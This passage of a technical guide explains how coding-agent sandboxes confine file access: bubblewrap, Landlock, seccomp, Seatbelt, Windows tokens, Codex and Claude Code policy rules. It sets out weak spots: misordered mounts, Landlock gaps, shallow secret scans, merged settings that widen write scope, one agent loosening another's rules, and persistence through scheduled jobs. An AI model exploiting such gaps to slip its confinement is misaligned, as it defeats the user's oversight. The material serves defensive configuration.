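| Operating-system sandbox around the shell | Forbidden access by any shell command or its descendants | File tools, MCP servers, hooks, and damage to files the agent may change | Whenever the agent runs builds, tests or installers |
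| Operating-system boundary around the whole harness | The same access, including through file tools, MCP servers and hooks | Damage to permitted files, and misuse of whatever the harness needs | For unattended work or untrusted projects |
| Capabilities in a typed language | Any access for which the agent's program holds no token | Ordinary programs started from inside the language | For new applications written entirely in that language |

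## How operating systems enforce file limits

Linux, macOS and Windows can all restrict a shell command and its descendant processes to chosen directories. On Linux, bubblewrap changes which files are visible to a process, while Landlock adds a check each time the process opens a file. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each request against a written profile. Windows bases its checks on identities, so OpenAI's Windows sandbox runs the agent's commands under a separate identity.

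The same policy can illustrate all four. Maya's agent may read any file and may write anywhere in `/home/maya/shop` except `/home/maya/shop/.git`. The `.git` directory is a protected path, meaning a read-only path inside a writable directory. Codex's default policy is similar.

### Bubblewrap and mount namespaces

Mounting attaches files to a directory, and the list of mounts determines what a process finds at each path. A mount namespace is a private copy of this list. A process with its own mount namespace can rearrange its mounts without changing what other programs see.

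Bubblewrap is a small program, usually installed as `bwrap`, that creates a mount namespace, sets up the mounts and runs a command inside it. It relies mainly on bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear at a chosen path, either writable or read-only. A bind mount does not copy files, so an edit made through it changes the original file.

OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the developer notes for Codex's Linux sandbox as of April 2026, lists the mounts Codex makes. For Maya's policy, a simplified command would be:

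```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --bind /home/maya/shop /home/maya/shop \
  --ro-bind /home/maya/shop/.git /home/maya/shop/.git \
  pytest -q
```

The first option makes the whole disk read-only, the second makes the project writable again, and the third makes `.git` read-only again.

| Path | After the first mount | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/maya/.bashrc` | Read | Read | Read |
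| `/home/maya/shop/src/cart.py` | Read | Read, write | Read, write |
| `/home/maya/shop/.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Read | Read, write | Read |
| `/home/maya/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Read | Read | Read |

The order matters because a later mount covers anything an earlier one placed at or below the same path. If Maya swapped the last two mounts, the writable project would cover the read-only `.git`, and the agent could change the hook. If the read-only mount of the whole disk came last, the agent could not write anywhere. Codex avoids both mistakes by applying broad paths before narrow ones. Its policy can therefore make `/repo` writable, block `/repo/a`, and make `/repo/a/b` writable again.

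If a protected path doesn't exist yet, the agent could create it. In a project with no `.codex` directory, for example, it could create one with its own Codex settings. Codex prevents this by mounting `/dev/null`, an empty device file, over the first missing part of the path. It does the same where part of the path is a symbolic link. However, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026), which covers all operating systems, describes `.codex` and `.agents` as protected only when they exist as directories.

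These mounts don't hide Maya's SSH key. To narrow the read scope, a harness can start from an empty directory tree and bind in only what the command needs, or it can mask individual files. Codex can mask every file that matches a pattern, such as those ending in `.env`. It looks for matches before it starts the command, so a matching file that appears while the command is running is not masked. If the search fails, Codex does not build the sandbox.

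Making mounts normally requires root. Bubblewrap avoids this with a user namespace, in which an ordinary user holds administrator rights that apply only to the namespace's own resources. Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces because they expose more of the kernel to attack. OpenAI's *Sandbox* (May 2026) warns that on Ubuntu 24.04, Codex may be unable to create a user namespace even after the user has installed bubblewrap. Ubuntu restricts programs through a system called AppArmor, and OpenAI recommends loading an AppArmor profile that exempts `bwrap` rather than lifting the restriction for every program.

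Codex also gives each command its own process namespace, so the command can't see other processes. The command gets a network namespace with no outside connection when network access is off. When Codex looks for `bwrap`, it ignores any copy in the current directory, so a malicious project can't supply a fake one there.

### Landlock

Landlock lets a Linux process restrict itself without root and without new namespaces. It has been part of Linux since version 5.13, although a distribution can leave it switched off. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's own documentation, gives the procedure. A harness would have a small helper program follow these steps and then start the agent's command:

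1. The helper creates a ruleset that lists the actions it controls, such as reading files, writing files and creating directories. The kernel will refuse every listed action unless a rule allows it. With one exception, it won't refuse actions missing from the list.
2. The helper opens each permitted directory and adds a rule with the actions allowed there and in everything below. The rule refers to the open directory, so replacing the path with a link afterwards doesn't redirect it.
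3. The helper gives up the chance to gain further rights by setting the `no_new_privs` flag.
4. The helper applies the ruleset to itself.

The restriction now covers the helper and every process it starts. They can't remove it, but they can layer more rulesets on top of it, up to 16 in total.

Within one layer, a single matching rule is enough to allow an action. Across layers, every layer must allow it. Let $D(p)$ contain the path $p$ and all directories above it, and let $G_\ell(d)$ be the actions that layer $\ell$ allows in $d$. Landlock allows action $a$ at $p$ exactly when

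$$\text{for every layer } \ell \text{ there is a } d \in D(p) \text{ with } a \in G_\ell(d).$$

The usual file permissions must allow the action as well.

This makes Maya's exception for `.git` difficult. A rule that allows writing in `shop` also covers everything below it, so adding a rule that allows only reading in `.git` changes nothing. A second layer doesn't help much, since it too can only list what is allowed. It would have to allow writing in `src`, `tests` and every other item in the project except `.git`. The agent then couldn't create a new file at the top of the project, because permission to create files in `shop` would also apply in `.git`.

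Salaün recommends giving directories different rights, such as read-only access to `~/doc` and write access to `~/tmp`. Git projects don't fit this pattern because the history sits inside the directory the agent has to edit. When Codex uses Landlock, it adds read-only mounts for the protected paths. It has to do this before applying Landlock's file restrictions, because a process under those restrictions can no longer change its mounts.

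What Landlock can restrict depends on the kernel version. Before the third version of its interface, Landlock couldn't stop a process from truncating a file (deleting some or all of its contents), so an agent barred from writing to Maya's `.bashrc` could still empty it. Landlock couldn't block connections to socket files, such as Docker's, until the ninth version. As of March 2026, no version restricted changes to a file's permission bits, so a command that couldn't read Maya's SSH key could still make it readable to other accounts. A read-only mount prevents that change.

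A process can also keep using files it opened before applying the ruleset, so a harness should close any it doesn't want to share before it starts the command.

Developers disagree about what a program should do on an older kernel. Salaün advises enforcing whatever protection is available, and his sample code doesn't treat a kernel without Landlock as an error. The sandbox described in *Sandlock* refuses to run without version 6 of the Landlock interface, which is available in Linux 6.12 and later. Salaün's advice suits a program such as a document viewer that adds protection to itself, since some protection is better than none. For an agent, refusing to run is safer, because the user may have turned off approval prompts on the assumption that the sandbox works.

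### Setuid programs and no_new_privs

A setuid (set-user-ID) program runs as the user who owns its file, and a setgid program runs with its file's group ID. `sudo` and `passwd` are both setuid programs owned by root. `passwd` is setuid because ordinary users need to change their own passwords but must not be able to edit the password file directly.

An agent could gain root's rights by exploiting a flaw in a setuid program owned by root, or by running `sudo` on a computer where Maya can use it without a password. A process with root's rights may be able to undo the mounts that confine it.

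Sandboxing can also make a setuid program behave dangerously. If an ordinary user could run one under arbitrary restrictions, the program might fail to read its settings or to give up its extra rights, and then continue as root. Landlock therefore requires a process without administrator rights to set `no_new_privs` before it applies a ruleset. Seccomp, Linux's system call filter, has the same requirement.

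When the flag is set, the kernel ignores setuid and setgid marks. If the agent runs `sudo`, the program starts but has only Maya's rights, so it can't run anything as root. Child processes inherit the flag, and no process can clear it.

The flag doesn't take away rights that a process already has. If Maya starts the harness as root, the agent's commands still run as root. It also doesn't affect services already running with more rights, such as the Docker daemon.

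### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Seccomp lets a process install a filter that the kernel runs before each system call. Based on the call's number and arguments, the filter determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or ends the process. Child processes inherit the filter, and no process can remove it.

Seccomp, Linux's system call filter, is a poor way to enforce file rules. A process that opens a file passes the kernel the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read that memory. It can block the system call for opening files, but it can't block access to just one file, such as a user's SSH key.

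A filter can instead pass a call to a supervisor, a trusted program outside the sandbox that can read the path. But another thread could change the path after the supervisor checks it and before the kernel uses it, the same race that affects a harness's path check. *Sandlock* avoids this race by leaving fixed path rules to Landlock. For network connections to particular hosts, its supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself.

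Seccomp is more useful for blocking whole kinds of activity that file rules don't cover, such as connecting to Unix sockets. Programs on the same computer communicate through these sockets, which often appear as files. A read-only mount doesn't stop a process from connecting to one, because connecting doesn't change the file. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2026, Claude Code relies on bubblewrap for file limits on Linux and offers an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets.

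Codex uses a seccomp filter mainly to restrict networking. In April 2026, OpenAI extended the filter to block two system calls that let one process read and write another's memory. Until then, a process running under the same user ID as the helpers that carry the sandbox's network traffic might have been able to inspect or change their memory. A list of blocked calls therefore needs upkeep even when the file rules are sound.

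### Seatbelt on macOS

On macOS, a harness writes a profile in Apple's sandbox language and passes it to `sandbox-exec`, which starts the command under that profile. The kernel then enforces the profile on the command and its child processes.

Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives a simplified example of the profile that Codex generates. Adapted to Maya's project on a Mac, its file rules would be:

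```
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/maya/shop"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/maya/shop/.git"))
```

The first line denies everything that no other rule allows, so a working profile also needs rules that let the command start programs. The next two lines allow reading everywhere and writing in the project. The last line makes an exception for `.git`. This takes only one line because Seatbelt accepts deny rules, whereas Landlock would need a list of everything else in the project. The deny rule has to come after the allow rule because Seatbelt applies the last rule that matches.

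Limiting which files a program can read is harder than limiting which it can write, because ordinary programs need to read many system files to run. When a user restricts reading on macOS, Codex can add a prepared list of permissions for system files. OpenAI describes this as a narrower alternative to allowing the whole `/System` directory.

Seatbelt comes with macOS, so users don't need to install it. But the documentation for *ai-jail 1.16.2*, another sandboxing tool for agents, describes `sandbox-exec` as a "legacy/deprecated Apple interface". Codex and Claude Code both depend on Seatbelt, so they would need a replacement if a future version of macOS removed the interface.

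### Restricted tokens on Windows

Windows identifies each user, group and login session by a security identifier (SID). Every file and folder has an access control list of what particular SIDs may do with it. Each process carries a token containing its SIDs and privileges, and Windows compares the token with the list when the process opens a file. A command run by an agent normally carries Maya's token, so it has all her access.

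Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains how OpenAI changed this. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or run the agent without restrictions. He considered three existing Windows features and rejected each:

- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need to access. A coding agent may run shells, compilers and package managers that nobody listed beforehand.
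- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. Codex needs to work on the user's real project with the user's installed tools, and Windows Home doesn't include this feature.
- Integrity levels stop a less trusted process from writing to more trusted files. For Codex to write to the project, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as less trusted, which would let any other low-trust process write there too.

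OpenAI's first design used a write-restricted token, which has an extra list of security identifiers (SIDs). A write succeeds only if both the user and at least one SID on that list have permission.

During setup, Codex creates a SID called `sandbox-write` that belongs to no real user. It gives this SID write access to the project and explicitly denies it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. If Maya uses this sandbox on a Windows computer, the agent can edit `cart.py` because both Maya and `sandbox-write` have permission. It can't change her SSH key because no SID on the extra list has permission, even though Maya does. It can read the key because the second check applies only to writes.

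The extra list also contains Everyone, a SID that covers all users, so writes to any folder that grants Everyone write access pass both checks, even outside the project. OpenAI described this as the main limitation of an earlier experimental sandbox on Windows, and Wiesen's design shares it.

Access lists are stored on disk, so changing the policy means changing permissions on the user's files, which can be slow in a large project. On macOS, Codex only has to generate a different sandbox profile.

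The first design's main weakness was its network protection. Codex set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore them. Windows Firewall can enforce a block, but its rules couldn't match processes by the extra SID in their tokens. A rule for Maya's account would also have blocked her own programs.

The current design therefore runs commands under one of two new local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and the firewall blocks outgoing traffic from the offline one. Commands still use a write-restricted token. Setup requires administrator rights to create the accounts and firewall rules, but the harness runs without those rights afterwards.

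The new accounts lack Maya's ordinary read access, so setup grants them permission to read her profile folder, the Windows folder and the folders where programs are installed. The accounts also required another helper program because Windows wouldn't reliably let the harness, running as Maya, start a command with a restricted token for another account. The harness starts the helper under the sandbox account, and the helper creates the restricted token and starts the command.

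InfoQ (2026) reported on the redesign in June 2026. OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 lists both designs as settings, named `elevated` and `unelevated`. Users who choose `unelevated` avoid the administrator prompt but get the weaker network protection.

### Which mechanisms current products use

Statements about these products go out of date quickly. Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 reports lists Landlock as Codex's Linux sandbox, which agrees with OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* (August 2025) and Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (November 2025). But OpenAI moved the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap in Codex version 0.115, and by April 2026 Landlock remained only as an older mode that users could turn on.

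The table lists the mechanisms described in each product's own documentation at the stated date. CodeBuddy Code is another coding agent.

| Product and date | macOS | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, August 2025 | Seatbelt | Landlock and seccomp | No sandbox when Wiesen joined in September 2025 |
| Codex, May 2026 | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap and seccomp | OpenAI's own sandbox, described above |
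| Claude Code, May to July 2026 | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap, with optional seccomp | WSL2, a container or a virtual machine |
| CodeBuddy Code, August 2026 | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap | CodeBuddy's own sandbox program |

Codex uses its Linux sandbox in WSL2. It stopped supporting WSL1 when it moved to bubblewrap, because WSL1 can't create the namespaces that bubblewrap needs.

All three products use operating-system features to confine a command and any processes it starts, so the basic guarantee depends less on the choice of product than on the rules each one applies.

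### Containers, user-mode kernels and virtual machines

Bubblewrap, Landlock and Seatbelt all depend on the host's kernel to block forbidden requests. A command that exploits a flaw in that kernel could escape all of them. Stronger isolation gives the command less direct access to the host's kernel.

Processes in a container, such as one run by Docker, still make system calls to the host's kernel. Like bubblewrap, a container uses namespaces, but it adds a packaged set of files and limits on resources such as memory. Its advantage for file limits is that it starts with its own files, so Maya's SSH key is absent unless someone shares it.

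gVisor places a user-mode kernel between the command and the host. This is an ordinary program that handles most of the command's system calls itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. Some build tools depend on exact kernel behavior and may run slowly or fail under it.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker runs small, fast-starting virtual machines called microVMs. It gives each one a virtual disk, so Maya's project would need to be copied in and the results copied out.

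*Sandlock* (May 2026) compares how long these systems take to start. Its sandbox combines Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor. The last column multiplies each startup time by 200 to estimate the total for an agent that runs 200 commands, each in a new sandbox.

| System | Kernel that handles the command's system calls | Startup time | Total for 200 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The host's | About 6 ms | 1.2 seconds |
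| Bubblewrap or Firejail, a similar tool | The host's | About 30 ms | 6 seconds |
| Firecracker | The virtual machine's own | About 100 ms | 20 seconds |
| gVisor | A user-mode kernel | About 200 ms | 40 seconds |
| Docker without root | The host's | About 300 ms | 60 seconds |

The researchers measured their own system, and one of them works for the company that develops it. They describe tests only for Sandlock, Docker running as root, and commands with no sandbox. They don't explain how they got the figures for bubblewrap, Firecracker, gVisor and rootless Docker, so those are rough guides.

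The startup test measured the median time over 20 runs of `/bin/echo`, a program that prints text. Sandlock added about 5 ms, while Docker's total time was roughly 44 times Sandlock's. In a test with Redis, a database, Sandlock's throughput was within normal variation of the unsandboxed result, while Docker's was about 76% of the unsandboxed result. Sandlock allowed or blocked access as intended in all ten checks of its limits. Ten checks can catch a broken rule, but they provide little evidence of how the sandbox would hold up against a skilled attacker.

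Greater isolation doesn't always mean a slower start. By these figures, Firecracker starts three times as fast as rootless Docker, even though it gives the command a separate kernel. Startup time also matters less if a container or virtual machine stays open for a whole session, because the user then waits the 100 or 300 ms only once. The researchers put a language model call at 100 ms to 10 seconds, so even starting a new sandbox for every command may add little to the total wait.

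The effort of bringing in files and tools often matters more. Sandlock ran Python, `make`, Node and `pytest` unmodified once the researchers allowed access to temporary directories, while a container or virtual machine needs its own copies of such tools. For Maya's everyday work on a project she trusts, a sandbox around each command is usually the practical choice. The Sandlock paper places kernel flaws out of scope and recommends a microVM for running hostile code from different customers on one machine. A microVM also makes sense if Maya wants an agent to run a program she suspects is malicious.

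Some users run a harness and its sandbox inside a container. The container's own restrictions can stop bubblewrap from creating namespaces. In that case, OpenAI suggests configuring the container to provide the isolation and turning off the Codex sandbox inside it. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects. OpenAI's sample container includes bubblewrap, so commands can still run in a tighter sandbox if the container permits one.

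## Writing the read and write rules

Maya still has to write the file policy that the operating system will enforce. She has to decide where commands may write, where they put temporary files, what they may read, which secrets they may not read, and which parts of the project are read-only. Claude Code, Codex and Zed have defaults for these choices. The defaults restrict writes tightly but allow almost all reads, so most of the user's work is restricting reads.

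### The writable directory

All three products base the write scope on the project the user opens. In Claude Code this is the working directory, in Codex a set of directories called workspace roots, and in Zed the folders open in the editor. If Maya starts Claude Code in `/home/maya` instead of `/home/maya/shop`, the agent can write to her documents and all her other projects.

Codex also checks whether a folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends write access to the workspace. Otherwise it recommends read-only mode, presumably because there is no history to restore from.

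Some tools need to write elsewhere, such as `kubectl`, which manages clusters of servers and writes to `~/.kube`. Maya could exclude the tool from the sandbox, but it would then run with all her access. Anthropic recommends adding that directory to a list called `allowWrite`, which lets every sandboxed command write there but keeps the other limits. She should not add directories that contain her installed programs or her shell's startup files, because programs outside the sandbox run files from those directories.

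Claude Code has two notations for paths, and confusing them can produce a rule that protects nothing. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that `/home/maya/.ssh` is an absolute path in the sandbox settings, but a single leading slash in a permission rule makes the path relative to the project. `Read(/home/maya/.ssh/**)` therefore refers to a nonexistent folder inside the shop project. The absolute form is `Read(//home/maya/.ssh/**)`. A path that starts with `~/` means the same thing in both notations.

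### Temporary directories

Compilers, test runners and installers write scratch files, usually in `/tmp` or the directory set in `$TMPDIR`. Many programs share `/tmp`, so write access there also covers files unrelated to the project.

Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a separate temporary directory for each user and sets `$TMPDIR` to its path. A program that ignores `$TMPDIR` and writes to `/tmp` fails. Commands outside the sandbox may have a different `$TMPDIR`, so Anthropic advises using the project directory to pass files between sandboxed and unsandboxed commands.

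Codex treats `/tmp` as part of the workspace, so commands can write anywhere in it that Maya's account can. On Linux, Zed gives each terminal call a new, empty `/tmp`, according to its documentation. This keeps the agent away from other programs' temporary files, but a command can't use a file the previous call left there.

On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and Seatbelt checks the resolved path. Anthropic notes that anyone who wraps the whole harness in its separate sandbox runtime has to allow writes to `/private/tmp`.

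### Why reading is open by default

By default, sandboxed commands in all three products can read nearly the whole computer. A build usually writes to a few places but reads from many, including interpreters, libraries, certificates and the settings of personal tools. Arrange Act Assert, a website for programmers, calls the default write boundary sensible because it covers most of what an agent needs, but no equally short list works for reading. A default that allowed reads only inside the project would break many builds on first use, and some users would probably turn the sandbox off.

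Leaving reads open by default exposes SSH keys in `~/.ssh`, cloud credentials in `~/.aws/credentials`, and `.env` files, which hold a program's settings and often its database password. A `.env` file is normally inside the project, so limiting reads to the project doesn't protect it. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. Commands also inherit environment variables by default, so they can read a token stored in one even if every credential file is blocked.

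Codex turns off network access for commands by default, so a command can't send a key out itself. Vaughan (2026) warns in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* that the key can still leak through tool output or the model's response.

### Denying named secrets

The least disruptive improvement is to leave reading open and block particular secrets. In Claude Code, Maya could put these rules in the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

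```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(./.env)",
      "Read(./.env.*)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

This list covers both the file tools and sandboxed commands. The `sandbox.credentials` setting covers environment variables as well as files. An entry in `deny` mode blocks a file or removes a variable before each sandboxed command runs, but it doesn't affect the file tools.

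Blocking a secret also stops legitimate programs from using it. If Maya blocks `~/.ssh`, `git push` over SSH may no longer find her key. Claude Code's `mask` mode is meant to solve this problem by giving the command a placeholder instead of the real token. When the command sends a request to a permitted host, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires a setting Anthropic still labels experimental. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files completely.

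Masking keeps the token out of the model's context, but a manipulated agent can still use the token to act on the permitted host. If Maya masks only the part of a file that matches a pattern, and the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default. Anthropic advises changing that default to `deny` when the file might contain a secret that the pattern misses.

Codex can block secrets by pattern. The rule `"**/*.env" = "deny"` is meant to cover every matching file in the project, at any depth. For Linux, WSL and Windows, OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends using `glob_scan_max_depth` to limit how deep Codex searches for matches, because a deep search slows startup. With a limit of 3, a `.env` file six directories down stays readable, and so does a matching file that appears after the search.

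The pattern also misses `.env.local`, because that name doesn't end in `.env`. Adding `**/.env.*` catches it but also hides `.env.example`, usually a harmless template that the agent may need. Neither pattern covers a password in `config/keys.json`.

Even a complete list of files doesn't cover every copy of a secret. If someone once committed `.env` to Git, the old version is still in the project's history, and all three products let commands read `.git`. Maya should replace any password in that old version, since a path rule can't block it without blocking the rest of the history.

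### Closing the read scope

A stricter policy closes the whole home directory and reopens only what the task needs. For Claude Code, Anthropic gives these rules:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

Programs in `/usr` remain readable. These rules have to go in the project's own settings file, because `.` means the project there. In Maya's user settings, `.` would mean `~/.claude`, and the project would remain blocked.

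makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* shows what this costs in practice. After closing the home directory, the software developers at makandra reopened Git's settings, two managers for versions of Ruby and Node, the list of known SSH servers, several caches and another project. They also run every `git` command outside the sandbox. The long list of exceptions gives some idea of how many personal files ordinary web development depends on.

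They recommend putting this configuration in the user settings, even though it includes `.` in `allowRead`. According to Anthropic, that entry wouldn't allow reads of the project from there. Anyone adapting the configuration would need to write out the project's path or move the entry.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* also closes the home directory, but runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, outside the sandbox so that it can use its login token. It concludes that neither the agent nor a sandboxed command can read the token file. But the agent can still run `gh` with all the access the token gives. An excluded program can also reveal the token if it has a command that prints its credentials. The only way to reduce that risk is to exclude just the few `gh` commands the agent needs.

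A closed path can also mislead the agent. With the home directory hidden on Linux, `cat ~/.aws/credentials` returns "No such file or directory" rather than "Permission denied". An agent may conclude that the file is missing and try to create it, much as the agent in Su and Wen's example invented a log file it couldn't find. Telling the agent which directories are closed is easy and may prevent this mistake.

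Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting blocks reads of home directories and mounted drives but keeps the working directories readable. It needs no path rules, so there is less to get wrong. Denying reads of specific paths is a reasonable minimum for everyday work. Blocking reads outside the working directories is worth the trouble when the agent runs unattended or the project contains unreviewed code.

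### Paths inside the project that stay read-only

The write scope includes the whole project, but some project files determine what other programs run or what the agent may do. The three products protect different sets of these files.

Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, along with `.codex` and `.agents` if they exist as directories. If `.git` is a file pointing to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Because a commit has to write to `.git`, `git commit` fails inside the sandbox and needs approval to run outside it.

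Claude Code protects only `hooks` and `config` inside `.git`, so commits work. Its list is longer elsewhere:

- In the working directory and the directories above it, Claude Code protects its own settings, skills, commands and hooks in `.claude`, as well as `.mcp.json`, which lists helper programs.
- In the working directory alone, it also protects shell startup files, `.gitconfig`, and the settings folders of two popular families of editors, `.vscode` and `.idea`.
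- It prevents commands from creating files named `HEAD`, `objects` or `refs` at the top of the working directory, because together they would make Git treat the directory as a repository.

These rules can interrupt ordinary work. If switching branches would replace a protected file, `git checkout` fails with the message "unable to unlink old". Maya can run that command herself in another terminal.

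Zed blocks sandboxed commands from writing to any Git metadata, even when the user has approved unrestricted writing. On Linux, though, Zed sets the restrictions only when it creates the sandbox, so a command running in a folder that isn't yet a Git repository could create a `.git` directory with any contents. Running `git init` before the agent starts protects the directory.

In Claude Code, an `allowWrite` entry for a protected path has no effect. A user can make such a path writable only by turning off all of the sandbox's file limits. Codex lets a user override the protection of `.codex` with an explicit rule.

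### Which rule wins

Rules overlap when a policy has exceptions. In a Codex permission profile (a named set of file and network rules), the rule with the more specific path takes precedence. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`.

As before, let $D(p)$ contain the path $p$ and all directories above it. Let $d^*$ be the longest path in $D(p)$ that any rule names. The access that Codex gives to $p$ is then

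$$\text{access}(p) = \max\{a : \text{a rule gives } a \text{ to } d^*\}, \qquad \text{read} < \text{write} < \text{deny}.$$

Suppose a profile denies `~/Documents` and allows writing in `~/Documents/codex`. For a file in the inner folder, $d^*$ is `~/Documents/codex`, so the agent can write there even though the parent is denied. Now suppose a profile allows writing to `$TMPDIR` and denies `/tmp`. On a computer where `$TMPDIR` is `/tmp`, the two rules tie because they name the same directory, and commands can't write to it.

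Claude Code's rule for reading files has changed, so older guides are out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic documented that `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead`. A guide that the University of Vermont updated on August 31 still describes the rule that way. By October, Anthropic had changed the rule so that the setting with the narrower path takes precedence.

The change affects whether a shell command can read Maya's `.env` file. Suppose she blocks reads of her home directory, reopens the project with `allowRead`, and denies `.env`. Under the old rule, the project's `allowRead` entry overrides the `.env` denial, so the command can read the file. Under the current rule, the denial applies because `.env` is a narrower path than the project. Anyone on an older version should check which rule it uses before relying on a denial inside a reopened directory.

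### How merged lists widen a scope

Claude Code reads settings from several levels. From highest to lowest, these are the organization's managed settings, the command line, the user's local settings for the project, the project's shared settings and the user's general settings. For most single values, such as whether the sandbox is on, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets one. For lists, Anthropic documents that Claude Code combines the entries from all levels, so a higher level's list doesn't replace a lower one's.

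This lets a write scope grow without anyone deciding to expand it. The table shows three entries that could apply when Maya works on her shop.

| Settings file | Entry | Why someone added it |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | `allowWrite` for `~/.kube` | Maya manages servers for another project |
| `shop/.claude/settings.json` | `allowWrite` for `~/shared-lib` | The team edits a shared library |
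| `shop/.claude/settings.local.json` | A permission rule allowing edits in `~/notes` | Maya was tired of approving edits to her notes |

Every sandboxed command in the shop can now write to all three directories. The last entry is the easiest to overlook because Maya wrote it for the Edit tool, but Claude Code also adds allowed edit paths to the sandbox's write scope. So an install script in one of the shop's dependencies could change her notes or her server settings.

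The same merging lets a developer allow reads of `~/.aws` after an administrator has blocked reads of the home directory. Setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` prevents this by limiting `allowRead` to the administrator's entries. Since version 2.1.285, a sandbox required by an administrator also ignores settings in a project's files that would loosen it, but most of a developer's own additions still apply. Users can see the combined settings in the Config tab of the `/sandbox` command.

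Telling Claude Code to skip a settings file is an unsafe way to undo an addition, because Claude Code also drops any Read deny rules in that file.

Codex also merges profiles that share a name. If the system's configuration and Maya's own both define `server`, a workspace root from either becomes part of the scope. A leftover `sandbox_mode` setting can do more damage. If any loaded configuration file contains this older setting, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the chosen profile, so Maya's denials in it would have no effect. Before relying on a profile, she should remove `sandbox_mode` from every configuration file.

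### One project under three policies

Maya's project contains `src`, `.env`, `.git` and `.devcontainer`, which holds instructions for building a development container. An editor may later carry out those instructions outside the sandbox. The project also has `.claude` and `.codex` directories, because her team uses both agents. She writes this Codex profile in her user configuration:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

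[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
":slash_tmp" = "deny"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".devcontainer" = "read"
".claude" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
"**/.env.*" = "deny"
```

The profile starts from `:workspace`, Codex's built-in profile for editing a project. It then blocks access to the whole disk, restores access to the system files that common tools need (`:minimal`), and blocks access to `/tmp`. The last group of rules applies inside the project. Before starting Codex, Maya points `$TMPDIR` to a new directory, `/home/maya/shop-tmp`, which the built-in profile makes writable. Tools installed in her home directory may need more `read` lines.

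The table gives the result for shell commands on Linux, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on and no rules added.

| Access | Claude Code defaults | Codex `:workspace` | Codex `shop` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change `src/cart.py` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read `.env` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Run `git commit` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Change `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
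| Change `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Change `.claude/settings.json` | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Change `.codex/config.toml` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Change `~/.ssh/config` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Write `/tmp/build.log` | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Write a file in `$TMPDIR` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

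Both sets of defaults keep the agent from changing Maya's SSH settings but let it read her private key. Each product also protects its own settings but not the other's, so Codex could loosen the rules for Claude Code and vice versa. The line for `.claude` in Maya's profile stops Codex from changing Claude Code's settings. To stop Claude Code from changing Codex's settings, she can add `./.codex` to `denyWrite`, the sandbox's list of write-protected paths, in the project's Claude Code settings.

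The precedence rule explains each result in the last column. Three rules cover `.git/hooks/pre-commit`: `deny` for the disk, `write` for the project, and `read` for `.git`. The `.git` rule has the longest path, so it takes precedence, and the agent can read the hook but not change it. Maya didn't write the `.git` rule, which comes from `:workspace`.

Suppose she removed the `extends` line and added `"." = "write"` to keep the project writable. The longest path covering the hook would then be the project, so the agent could change the hook. For the same reason, `git commit` would start to work and `.codex/config.toml` would become writable. The agent would lose write access to `$TMPDIR`, because that permission also came from the built-in profile. She could not tell from the remaining text that the protections were gone.

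This mistake is easy to make because the first full example in OpenAI's documentation has no `extends` line. The example makes `.devcontainer` read-only but has no rule for `.git` or `.codex`. OpenAI advises extending a built-in profile to keep its protections, so anyone copying the example should add an `extends` line.

Codex's permission profiles are still in beta, and their syntax has already changed. Vaughan's guide from April 2026 uses `"none"` to block access to a path and `":project_roots"` to refer to the project. OpenAI now uses `"deny"` and `":workspace_roots"`. On Windows, the weaker `unelevated` sandbox can't enforce some policies that mix readable and writable paths, and Codex won't run a command under a policy it can't enforce.

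## Preventing cron jobs and other code that runs later

Maya's file policy applies to the agent's commands and everything they start, but not to programs that the computer's scheduler starts, even if the agent chose them. To prevent persistence, she also has to block the agent's access to the files and sockets that a command can use to make something else run later.

### How cron runs a job

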